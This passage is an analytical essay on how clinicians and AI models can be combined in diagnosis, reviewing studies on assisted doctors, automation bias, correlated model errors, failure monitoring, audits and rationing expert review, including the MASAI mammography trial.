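Among doctors who answered before seeing the model's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw it and fell in 12, so the model plainly helped them. It is less clear that the doctors improved on the model's answers, because neither group scored higher than the model alone, and the small differences could be due to chance. If the true scores are equal, a clinic that adds a doctor to the model pays for more than ten minutes of the doctor's time per case without gaining accuracy.

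Reviews of the wider medical literature agree that models help doctors and have few disagreements, mostly because good studies are scarce. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 doctors and found a gain of 0.20 standard deviations over unassisted doctors. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied stricter criteria and included ten studies, only two of which measured accuracy in a comparable way. Its estimate is too imprecise to be of much use, since it is compatible with assisted doctors being right anywhere from a twelfth as often to 33 times as often as unassisted ones.

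Wang and colleagues found a gain of about five percentage points in combined scores on diagnosis and treatment, but their predicted range for a new setting runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In the studies that also tested the model alone, assisted doctors did not consistently outperform it.

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these reviews, covers 52 clinical studies of medical AI in general. It found that AI helped clinicians, but that a clinician with AI rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. That is a good reason to give junior clinicians a model, but it isn't evidence that they improve on what the model does alone.

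### Who answers first

Liu and colleagues also found that clinicians gained more from the AI's output when they saw it together with the case than when they made their own judgement first. Similarly, doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, although the three-point difference in the overall score could be due to chance.

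The model should not always answer first. When it is more accurate than the clinician, anything that draws the clinician towards its answers raises the clinician's score, but a clinician who copied every answer would match the model and contribute nothing. Asking for the clinician's answer first, as the mediated clinic does, records what they thought before they saw the model's.

The model's analysis also needs to be independent of the doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses also appeared in the model's supposedly independent analysis in 3% of cases when the model went first and 48% when the doctor did. The model's input included the doctor's answers, and an instruction to disregard them did not reliably work. Such a second opinion may repeat the doctor's mistakes and make them look confirmed. Software could avoid this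 by withholding the doctor's answer until the model has produced its own.

Lam and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Digital Health*, gave a model's list of possible diagnoses to resident physicians, who are still in specialist training, and gave residents' lists to models. They used 35 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital and five models, of which OpenAI's o1 performed best. Residents made better lists after seeing o1's. The models also placed the correct diagnosis first more often when they received the pooled lists of several residents, but a single resident's list sometimes improved a model's answer and sometimes made it worse.

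The last result is discouraging for a clinic with one junior clinician. It may be due to the method, though, because a simple prompt doesn't specify how much weight the model should give one resident's list. The Bayesian rule described earlier sets that weight from the resident's record.

A person and a model can also work at the same time. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The comparison somewhat favors the assistant, because doctors without it could not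 look anything up. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

The assistant ran in the background even when doctors could not see it, so Cusacovich and colleagues could examine the consultations in which its leading suggestions were wrong. The doctor's first diagnosis agreed with a wrong suggestion 55.8% of the time when the suggestions were visible and 38.8% of the time when they were hidden. The difference is suggestive but not statistically conclusive. Even with the suggestions hidden, doctors often made the same mistake as the assistant, and in those cases changing who answers first cannot make the doctor an independent check.

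### Alerts instead of answers

A model can also review the person's work in the background and issue an alert only when it detects a problem. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used such a system on a large scale. Clinical officers provide most of the care there, with three years of academic training, a one-year internship, and often no senior colleague to consult. They therefore resemble the junior clinician more than the hospital doctors in most trials do.

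The first version of Penda's decision support system, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave feedback only when a clinical officer pressed a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which officers had used it and judged that the feedback in 115 of them contained a potentially harmful recommendation. The officers adopted that recommendation fully or partly in 67 of the 115 consultations and did not act on it in the other 48.

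Those 48 cases are hard to count as successful overrides, because there is no sign that officers filtered out the bad advice. They made no changes after 62% of all feedback, but ignored only 42% of the harmful recommendations. However, the tool reduced a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 consultations, more than the 67 in which harmful advice got through, and follow-up found no patient whom the advice had harmed.

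The second version runs whenever the officer finishes a section of the patient's record. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice that the officer may open or ignore, and a red alert interrupts the officer, who must read and acknowledge it before continuing. The officer still makes every decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that much depended on the details of this design. In early tests, the alerts appeared only when the patient was leaving for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. When alerts were triggered too easily, officers began to ignore them.

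Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits, some to officers who had the tool and some to officers who did not. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. That is about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Over the study, the share of visits in which an officer's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that officers learned from the alerts. One weakness is that the researchers included employees of Penda and OpenAI. Another is that the physicians saw only the written records, and a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes can improve the records without improving the care.

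A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or an unplanned transfer to a hospital. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher.

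The trial therefore neither showed a benefit nor ruled out a modest one. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which is a large improvement to expect from a tool when so few patients fare badly anyway. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the records again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool.

In the trial, physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the officer's decision justified in only 284 cases. Only 82 alerts gave neutral or unsafe advice, so at least 634 of the other 716 decisions concerned good advice, and the larger loss in this setting came from officers not fully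 using it.

Replacing the officers with the model would not necessarily recover that loss, because the model worked from what the officers typed after questioning and examining the patient. Nobody tested how it would perform without the officers.

### The case for leaving doctors out

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist, and three co-authors go further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the *JAMA* essay of August 2026. They argue that language models already match or outperform doctors at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, they argue, asking people to correct it is likely to make the results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some of this work by 2030.

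Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out the evidence behind the essay. Emanuel and colleagues cite the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies to support the claim that people worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them. They attribute the effect partly to loss of skill and partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even when one knows it is more accurate than one's own judgement. About 75% of studies have found this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. In the override formula, algorithm aversion raises the share of the model's right answers that people change to wrong ones.

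This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the essay's. In the 2024 analysis, a person almost always made the final decision, so its results count against letting a weaker person overrule a stronger model. They provide little evidence about using a rule to weigh the two answers, which is how Zöller and colleagues improved on their models.

The evidence that AI outperforms doctors includes some very large differences:

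- OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists managed 15.9% on 302 of them.
- Google's medical system AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of 159 simulated consultations, compared with 37% for primary care doctors.
- A Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as doctors did, but the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
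- Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

Only the diabetes trial involved live treatment, and its task was narrow. In a written case, somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and decided what to record. Everett and colleagues say they took these skills for granted in their cases instead of testing them. Results on written cases are therefore good evidence that a model can reason from a finished record better than an unaided doctor, but poor evidence that a clinic could do without the person who produces the record. If the junior clinician is the one who hears that a patient got lost on the way home, removing that clinician also changes the information the model receives. Simulated consultations such as AMIE's do test how well a system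 asks questions, though not with real patients.

The physician Sumant Ranji raises a different objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He argues that decades of quality improvement in medicine have shown that better scores on measurable steps do not always mean better care. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which the records improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. His warning about how to measure success is fair, but the trial cannot show whether AI alone would do better, because it only compared clinical officers with and without a model.

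Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that a few recent studies still found doctors as good as AI or better, and that models can behave unpredictably under adversarial testing. They also accept that people will stay involved in surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures, and that liability, regulation and payment rules limit how far anyone can test AI alone on real patients. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they also make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

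The essay discounts an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet it relies on GPT-4's score of 92% in the trial by Goh and colleagues, and GPT-4 is also outdated. The use of old models probably understates what AI alone can do now, and it means that few of these studies show how well doctors would work with a current model. Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in the outcome. Medical Economics reports that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which epocrates describes as an AI clinic company, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

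The doctors' associations reject the conclusion. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that AI should assist doctors, and the American College of Physicians says AI should have only a supportive role in clinical decisions. According to Axios, a framework that the American Medical Association released in August with the Digital Medicine Society lists human connection, clinical judgement and responsible stewardship of technology among a doctor's enduring responsibilities. Trials of diagnostic accuracy can test clinical judgement but have little bearing on connection or stewardship.

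## Whether a person protects the system when the model fails

A clinician who corrects 40% of a model's errors and spoils 3% of its right answers lowers the accuracy of a 95% accurate system by 0.85 percentage points. But the 95% figure describes the conditions in which the model was tested. A hospital may replace its scanners, a software update may go wrong, or the clinic may begin to see different patients. One argument for keeping the clinician is that a small loss in normal times is worth accepting for protection against a model that fails when conditions change.

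### What the insurance costs

Suppose a failure cuts the model's accuracy to 50%, and the clinician goes on correcting and spoiling answers at the same rates. Out of 1,000 patients, the clinician now corrects 200 of the 500 errors and spoils 15 of the 500 right answers, a gain of 18.5 points. If f is the share of all cases that the failure affects, keeping the clinician pays when

18.5 × f > 0.85 × (1 − f),

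which means f above about 4.4%. If the clinician corrects only 10% of the errors during a failure, the gain shrinks to 3.5 points and the threshold rises to about 20%.

If the model fails once a year and patients arrive evenly, 4.4% of the year's cases is 16 days of failure, and 20% is about ten weeks. Having a person correct the model's answers one by one is therefore most useful to a clinic that would take months to discover that its model had stopped working.

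The calculation treats a hundred mistakes in one week as no worse than a hundred spread over the year. A clinic that considers the concentrated mistakes worse could reasonably set a lower threshold for keeping the clinician.

The mediator itself offers little protection. If the model fails but stays confident, the greedy rule replaces right labels with wrong ones without calling the senior doctor. UMPIRE would make extra requests only if the failure made plausible versions of the model disagree again. That might happen with scans unlike any in the training set, but probably not with familiar-looking scans whose correct labels have changed.

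### Whether people notice

The insurance argument depends on people continuing to correct errors when a model they have learned to trust breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They told 48 physicians and final-year medical students, more than a third of them students, that an AI system could classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with 96% accuracy. Each participant then judged 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers had edited the system's answers so that 90% were correct in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth.

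The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about it had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable.

The physicians' 58% is only eight percentage points better than chance. The system was wrong every time in the last block, so they corrected 58% of its errors, well above the 40% in the earlier calculation. But there were only two possible answers, so someone who ignored the system and tossed a coin would have corrected half of them.

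In the first block, the physicians were also about 8.5 points less accurate than the system they were supervising, ten times the loss assumed above. With that loss and a gain of 58 points during a total failure, keeping the physicians would be more accurate overall than relying on the system alone only if total failure affected more than about 13% of cases.

Half of the physicians had to classify each recording before seeing the system's answer, and could then change their minds. Researchers call this cognitive forcing and often recommend it as a remedy for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's answer even when it is wrong. It didn't help, and in the last block the physicians who answered first ended up at 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the system's answer first. This is surprising because Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in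 which clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement.

The physicians' first answers matter more for the mediated clinic. The accuracy of these unaided answers did not decline significantly from block to block, and in the last three blocks it was higher than the accuracy of assisted answers. The physicians had the information they needed but gave it up when they revised their answers. Their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves when they disagreed with the system because it was advertised as accurate. A first answer is therefore much safer if somebody records and uses it than if the person who gave it can quietly revise it.

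The experiment has limits. The failure was sudden and total, every physician completed the blocks in the same order, and the task tested a single skill without a patient in the room. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording to give physicians another clue that something was wrong. A subtler failure would do less damage but would presumably be harder to notice.

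### Planted errors

Trials in which researchers plant errors in a model's advice have had similar results. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

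The average understates the errors' effect because only half of the cases contained them. If the physicians did equally well on the unaltered cases, the planted errors lowered their scores by about 23 points on the altered ones. Consulting the model was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted it. The trial had no group without any advice, so it cannot show whether bad recommendations made physicians perform worse than they would have alone.

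*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) measured how a biased model affects clinicians' diagnoses. The study's 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure and were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. Regulators have suggested that explanations would help people catch a model's errors, but adding them to the biased model recovered only 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

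On these figures, giving the clinicians the model raises their overall accuracy only if its predictions are biased in fewer than about a fifth of cases, since 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) is 20%. A person influenced by a failing model can be a worse safeguard than the same person working without it.

Experience helps, though less than one might hope. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The results give both rates in the override formula directly, so the last column can be worked out from the other two:

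| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Model accuracy above which they stop helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

An inexperienced radiologist with these rates would not improve even on a model whose accuracy had fallen to 50%. The column is probably too harsh, because the scale has several categories and a rating can be off by only one. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the study measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, which may differ from how they treat a tool they use every day.

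In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied real mistakes made by a commercial AI system. Ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme examined 60 sets of mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often. But when the AI had flagged a harmless feature, the readers cleared more of the healthy patients with its help than without it.

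The study used ten readers and a set of cases chosen to contain many AI errors, so it cannot show how often this happens in practice. But the difference between false alarms and missed problems matters for systems that issue alerts, like the one at Penda Health. People can inspect a false alarm and dismiss it, but if the model stops raising alarms, they have nothing to inspect. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers for this reason.

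Checking a model's answer against other sources does not reliably protect against its errors. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people without specialist knowledge who knew that a model was right most of the time but not always. After researching its answers online, they became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In a separate experiment, reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Recchia and colleagues also cite 2021 work by Liu and colleagues, in which people working with a model did no better than the model alone on cases unlike its training data, where having a human involved should help.

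### A second model instead of a person

A clinic could have a second model check the first. It would not get tired or defer to a colleague, and it would usually be cheaper than a human checker. But it would be less useful the more often it made the same mistakes as the first model.

For a question with two answers, let p₁ and p₂ be the two models' error rates and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of cases in which both are wrong, so that neither raises an objection, is

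p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to cases where two models accept the same false claim. If two models are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of cases, so the second model exposes 95% of the first one's errors. At a correlation of 0.60, which Shi and colleagues measured between two models, both are wrong on 3.1% of cases and the second exposes only 38%.

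Highly correlated errors seem to be normal among models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be less independent as checks on each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which it contrasts with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

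Buying the second model from another company helps less than it seems to. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of 15 open models on the same claims, using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, that share rose slightly. Correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors. The rest would occur even if the errors were independent, because both models are often wrong.

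Adding more models runs into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is equivalent to four to six independent votes. That estimate probably makes people look better than they are, because it treats each person's answer as a random draw and counts the human annotators' most common answer as correct.

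A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best one. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it. Better selection would still not help on questions that every model gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models in one test failed on the same 5.2% of maths problems, more than twice the share predicted by the correlations between pairs of models, though this finding rests on only 17 problems.

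People are not fully independent of models, as the 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured suggests. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* also found that people's and models' forecasting errors were positively correlated. Prompts meant to change this, such as ones telling the model to argue against its first thoughts or rely on different information, made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

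All these correlations come from working models answering ordinary questions. In a malfunction, a checker's value depends on whether it relies on the part that broke. If one company's model gets a bad update, another company's model is unaffected and should be an excellent safeguard. But a faulty scanner sends the same distorted image to both models. The junior clinician also has information from talking to the patient, unless the job has been reduced to reading the file on a screen.

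Second opinions from other models can also help a person review a model's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial with 72 physicians, in which the researchers again planted errors in three of six cases. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on how three models from different families rated the recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians without these aids. But because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, the three models had no particular reason to share them. The traffic light would probably work less well on ChatGPT's own mistakes.

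### Watching the pattern instead of the case

Totals across many cases can clearly show a failure that is nearly invisible in any one of them. In the heart-sound experiment, the physicians' accuracy implies that they overrode at most 29% of the system's answers in the first block and at least 58% in the last. Most of them did not notice that the system had deteriorated, but a hospital that counted overrides would have seen them at least double. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions than physicians who are treating patients under time pressure.

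The same kind of count works with independent first answers, and it can reveal that a model has broken even when the person is much too inaccurate to correct a working model case by case. Suppose a task has two labels, the model is right 95% of the time, a junior clinician is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 32% of patients. If the model's accuracy falls to 50%, they disagree on 50%. If the clinic raises an alarm whenever they disagree on more than 42 of 100 patients, the alarm has about a 93% chance of catching the failure within a hundred patients and just over a 1% chance of going off when the model is working.

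If only the first model fails, a second model gives a clearer signal than a person does. Two models that are each 95% accurate and have a correlation of 0.60 disagree on about 4% of cases, and this would rise to around 50% if only one collapsed. But if a shared fault leads both to the same wrong labels, they will still agree. A clinic worried about problems with scanners and patient records, which could affect both models, therefore has more reason to keep a person's independent answers than a clinic worried only about software updates.

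A rising rate of disagreement between the model and the junior clinician does not show which of them has changed, since the clinician may be new or overworked. Someone has to check a sample of cases against an independent answer. Random audits do this by sending patients to the senior doctor whether or not anyone has doubts about them. Choosing cases at random is a poor way to train the model but a good way to detect failure, because the sample can include cases where the model is confident and wrong.

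Suppose the clinic sees a hundred patients a week and audits a random ten. After two weeks it has 20 expert labels, and it raises an alarm if the model got four or more of them wrong:

| Model's true accuracy | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 95% (working normally) | 1.6% |
| 85% | 35% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

The audits would almost certainly reveal a collapse to 50% within two weeks. This is just under the 16 days that a failure must last for the reviewing clinician in the first calculation to break even, so a clinic with one such failure a year would do slightly better on average with the audits alone. If the senior doctor can do only two audits a week, the same evidence takes ten weeks to collect, and even a clinician who catches 10% of the errors roughly breaks even. Audits are also slow to reveal a modest decline, and until they detect a problem, they correct errors only for the patients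 in the sample.

Drift monitoring needs no expert. Software tracks the data going into the model and the labels coming out, and raises an alarm if, say, the average age of patients or the share labelled "at risk" moves outside its usual range. It covers every patient, but harmless changes can set off the alarm, and it misses failures in which the data and the mix of labels look normal but the labels go to the wrong patients.

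Other automatic checks have similar blind spots. Researchers quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* propose testing AI regularly, as British mammogram readers are tested. A fixed set of test images would catch a bad update but not a fault in the clinic's own scanner. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking two models about a claim and its opposite, only one of which can be true. If both models label both claims true, they must share a mistake, and people can detect it without knowing the right answer. The check finds nothing if both models confidently label only the false claim true.

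A clinic that relies on people to review the model's answers can test whether they catch errors. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests planting known errors among the model's answers and counting how many the reviewers correct. Without that count, the correction rate in the insurance argument is only an assumption. The planted cases have to resemble real failures, and someone has to restore the right answers before the planted errors affect a patient. The radiologist Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends writing one line about every disagreement with the model, which after a year shows where the model fails in that department.

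On this evidence, a person who only reviews the model's answers, or a panel of similar models that all agree, makes the system look protected more reliably than it actually protects it. Recording independent answers and auditing at random protect the system much better, provided that someone monitors the results and has the authority to switch the model off.

If a clinic switches off a failing model, someone else has to label the patients in the meantime. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians gave better answers unaided than when they supervised the failing system, so turning it off would have been the right decision. A clinic can do that if its junior clinicians still make their own diagnoses. If they have spent years approving a model's labels, their skills may have faded. Schlicker and colleagues raise this risk as a reason to keep asking for independent assessments, even though these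 take longer. If the clinic has dismissed its junior clinicians, every patient has to wait for the senior doctor.

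## Why the expert cannot decide every case

The advantage of sending every patient to the senior doctor is that this doctor gives the best answers. Jarrett and colleagues treat the expert's label as correct by definition. Under that assumption, a clinic that relied on the expert alone would never mislabel anyone, and neither the junior clinician nor the model could improve on it. The case against relying on the expert alone must therefore rest on the cost of the expert's time, the number of patients one person can see, the delay for those waiting, the mistakes that real experts make, and the need for someone to replace them.

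### Cost, capacity and delay

Suppose a clinic uses a model to answer a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 patients, and the model is right 85% of the time. An expert who examined everyone would correct 150 mistakes and leave the other 850 answers unchanged. Examining everyone is worthwhile only if the burden of one examination is less than 15% of the harm from one mistake. That may well be true when the mistake is a missed case of dementia, and a clinic with enough senior doctors should then let them decide.

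Few clinics have enough experts to examine every patient. If 100 patients arrive each week and the senior doctor can examine ten, the waiting list grows by 90 a week. After a year it holds 4,680 people, and the last of them will wait nine years. Breast screening has a milder form of this problem. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries find this hard to sustain because experienced breast radiologists are scarce. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, predicts that the workload will grow as guidelines extend screening to younger and older women.

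Delays begin before the expert runs out of hours, because patients arrive irregularly and some examinations take longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the length of an average examination, where u is the share of time the doctor is busy. If examinations average one hour, patients wait on average 4 working hours when the doctor is busy 80% of the time, 19 hours at 95% and 99 hours at 99%. A clinic therefore has to leave some of its senior doctor's time free if it wants quick answers.

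### Which cases the expert should see

Suppose the senior doctor can review only 150 of the 1,000 patients, and the clinic uses the model's label for the other 850. If the clinic picks the 150 at random, the model will have mislabeled about 15% of them, so the doctor will find about 22 errors.

A junior clinician who is right only 70% of the time can nearly double that. If the junior clinician's errors are independent of the model's, the two disagree on 360 patients:

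- 105 on whom the junior clinician is right and the model wrong (1,000 × 0.15 × 0.70)
- 255 on whom the model is right and the junior clinician wrong (1,000 × 0.85 × 0.30)

The model is wrong in 29% of its disagreements with the junior clinician, so a senior doctor who reviews 150 of those cases at random will find about 44 model errors. To find as many by choosing at random from all patients, the senior doctor would have to examine 292. The junior clinician therefore saves the senior doctor about 142 examinations, despite being wrong in most of the disagreements.

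This calculation assumes that the senior doctor is always right and that the junior clinician answers without seeing the model's label. It also leaves 45 patients whom both mislabel, and no review of disagreements will ever find them. The most important assumption is independence. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, and at that level most of the gain disappears:

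| Correlation between errors | Disagreements | Model errors among them | Found in 150 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 105 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 295 | 72 | 37 |
| 0.41 | 226 | 38 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 196 | 23 | 18 |

Disagreement between the junior clinician and the model is a useful trigger for consulting the expert only if it happens more often when the model is wrong than when it is right. If their errors are independent, the clinician disagrees with 70% of the model's wrong labels and 30% of its right ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.41, the clinician disagrees with 25% of the wrong labels and 22% of the right ones, so disagreement is very weak evidence that the model is wrong. Above a correlation of about 0.45, the clinic would do better to choose patients for the expert at random.

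Random review is also a weak competitor, because the model can pick out doubtful cases itself. Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one about 73% of the time in Shi and colleagues' data. If a clinic's model did equally well, and its confidence scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of the same width, the four ways of choosing 150 patients would compare like this:

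| Patients the senior doctor reviews | Model errors found |
|---|---|
| Any, at random | 22 |
| Any on whom the junior clinician and the model disagree | 44 |
| Those on whom the model is least confident | 55 |
| The least confident of the disagreements | 69 |

Choosing cases for expert review by the model's confidence alone works better than choosing them by disagreement alone, and it needs no junior clinician. Using both works better than either, provided that the junior clinician's errors are independent of the model's confidence. Finding 69 errors from confidence alone would take about 209 reviews, so adding the junior clinician saves the senior doctor roughly 60 examinations per 1,000 patients. This saves money only if each of the junior clinician's answers costs less than about a seventeenth of an expert examination. A clinic that hired someone only to provide a second answer would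 probably lose money. But if the junior clinician already has to see the patients to take their history and run the tests, recording a label adds almost no cost.

The mediator described earlier makes little use of this, since UMPIRE's discount on requests ignores the junior clinician's label.

### A screening programme that rations its specialists

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested a way to ration expert time in screening more than 100,000 women. For half of the women, two radiologists read each examination, as is standard. For the other half, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The system also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more, and the radiologists were told to look at the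 marks only after their own reading.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) adds the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers behind the rates.

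| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists found 76 more cancers with the AI system than without it, while doing 44% fewer readings. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings with the system and 2.4 without it. Finding more cancers at screening is not clearly a benefit if the extra ones would never have caused harm, but most of these were small invasive cancers, and the number of low-grade early lesions did not rise. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. This range excludes the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit,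 but it doesn't establish a decrease.

The AI system in this trial both assigned readings and marked suspicious areas, and the trial cannot separate their effects. The assignment rule must account for nearly all of the reduction in readings, but the marks may account for much of the extra detection.

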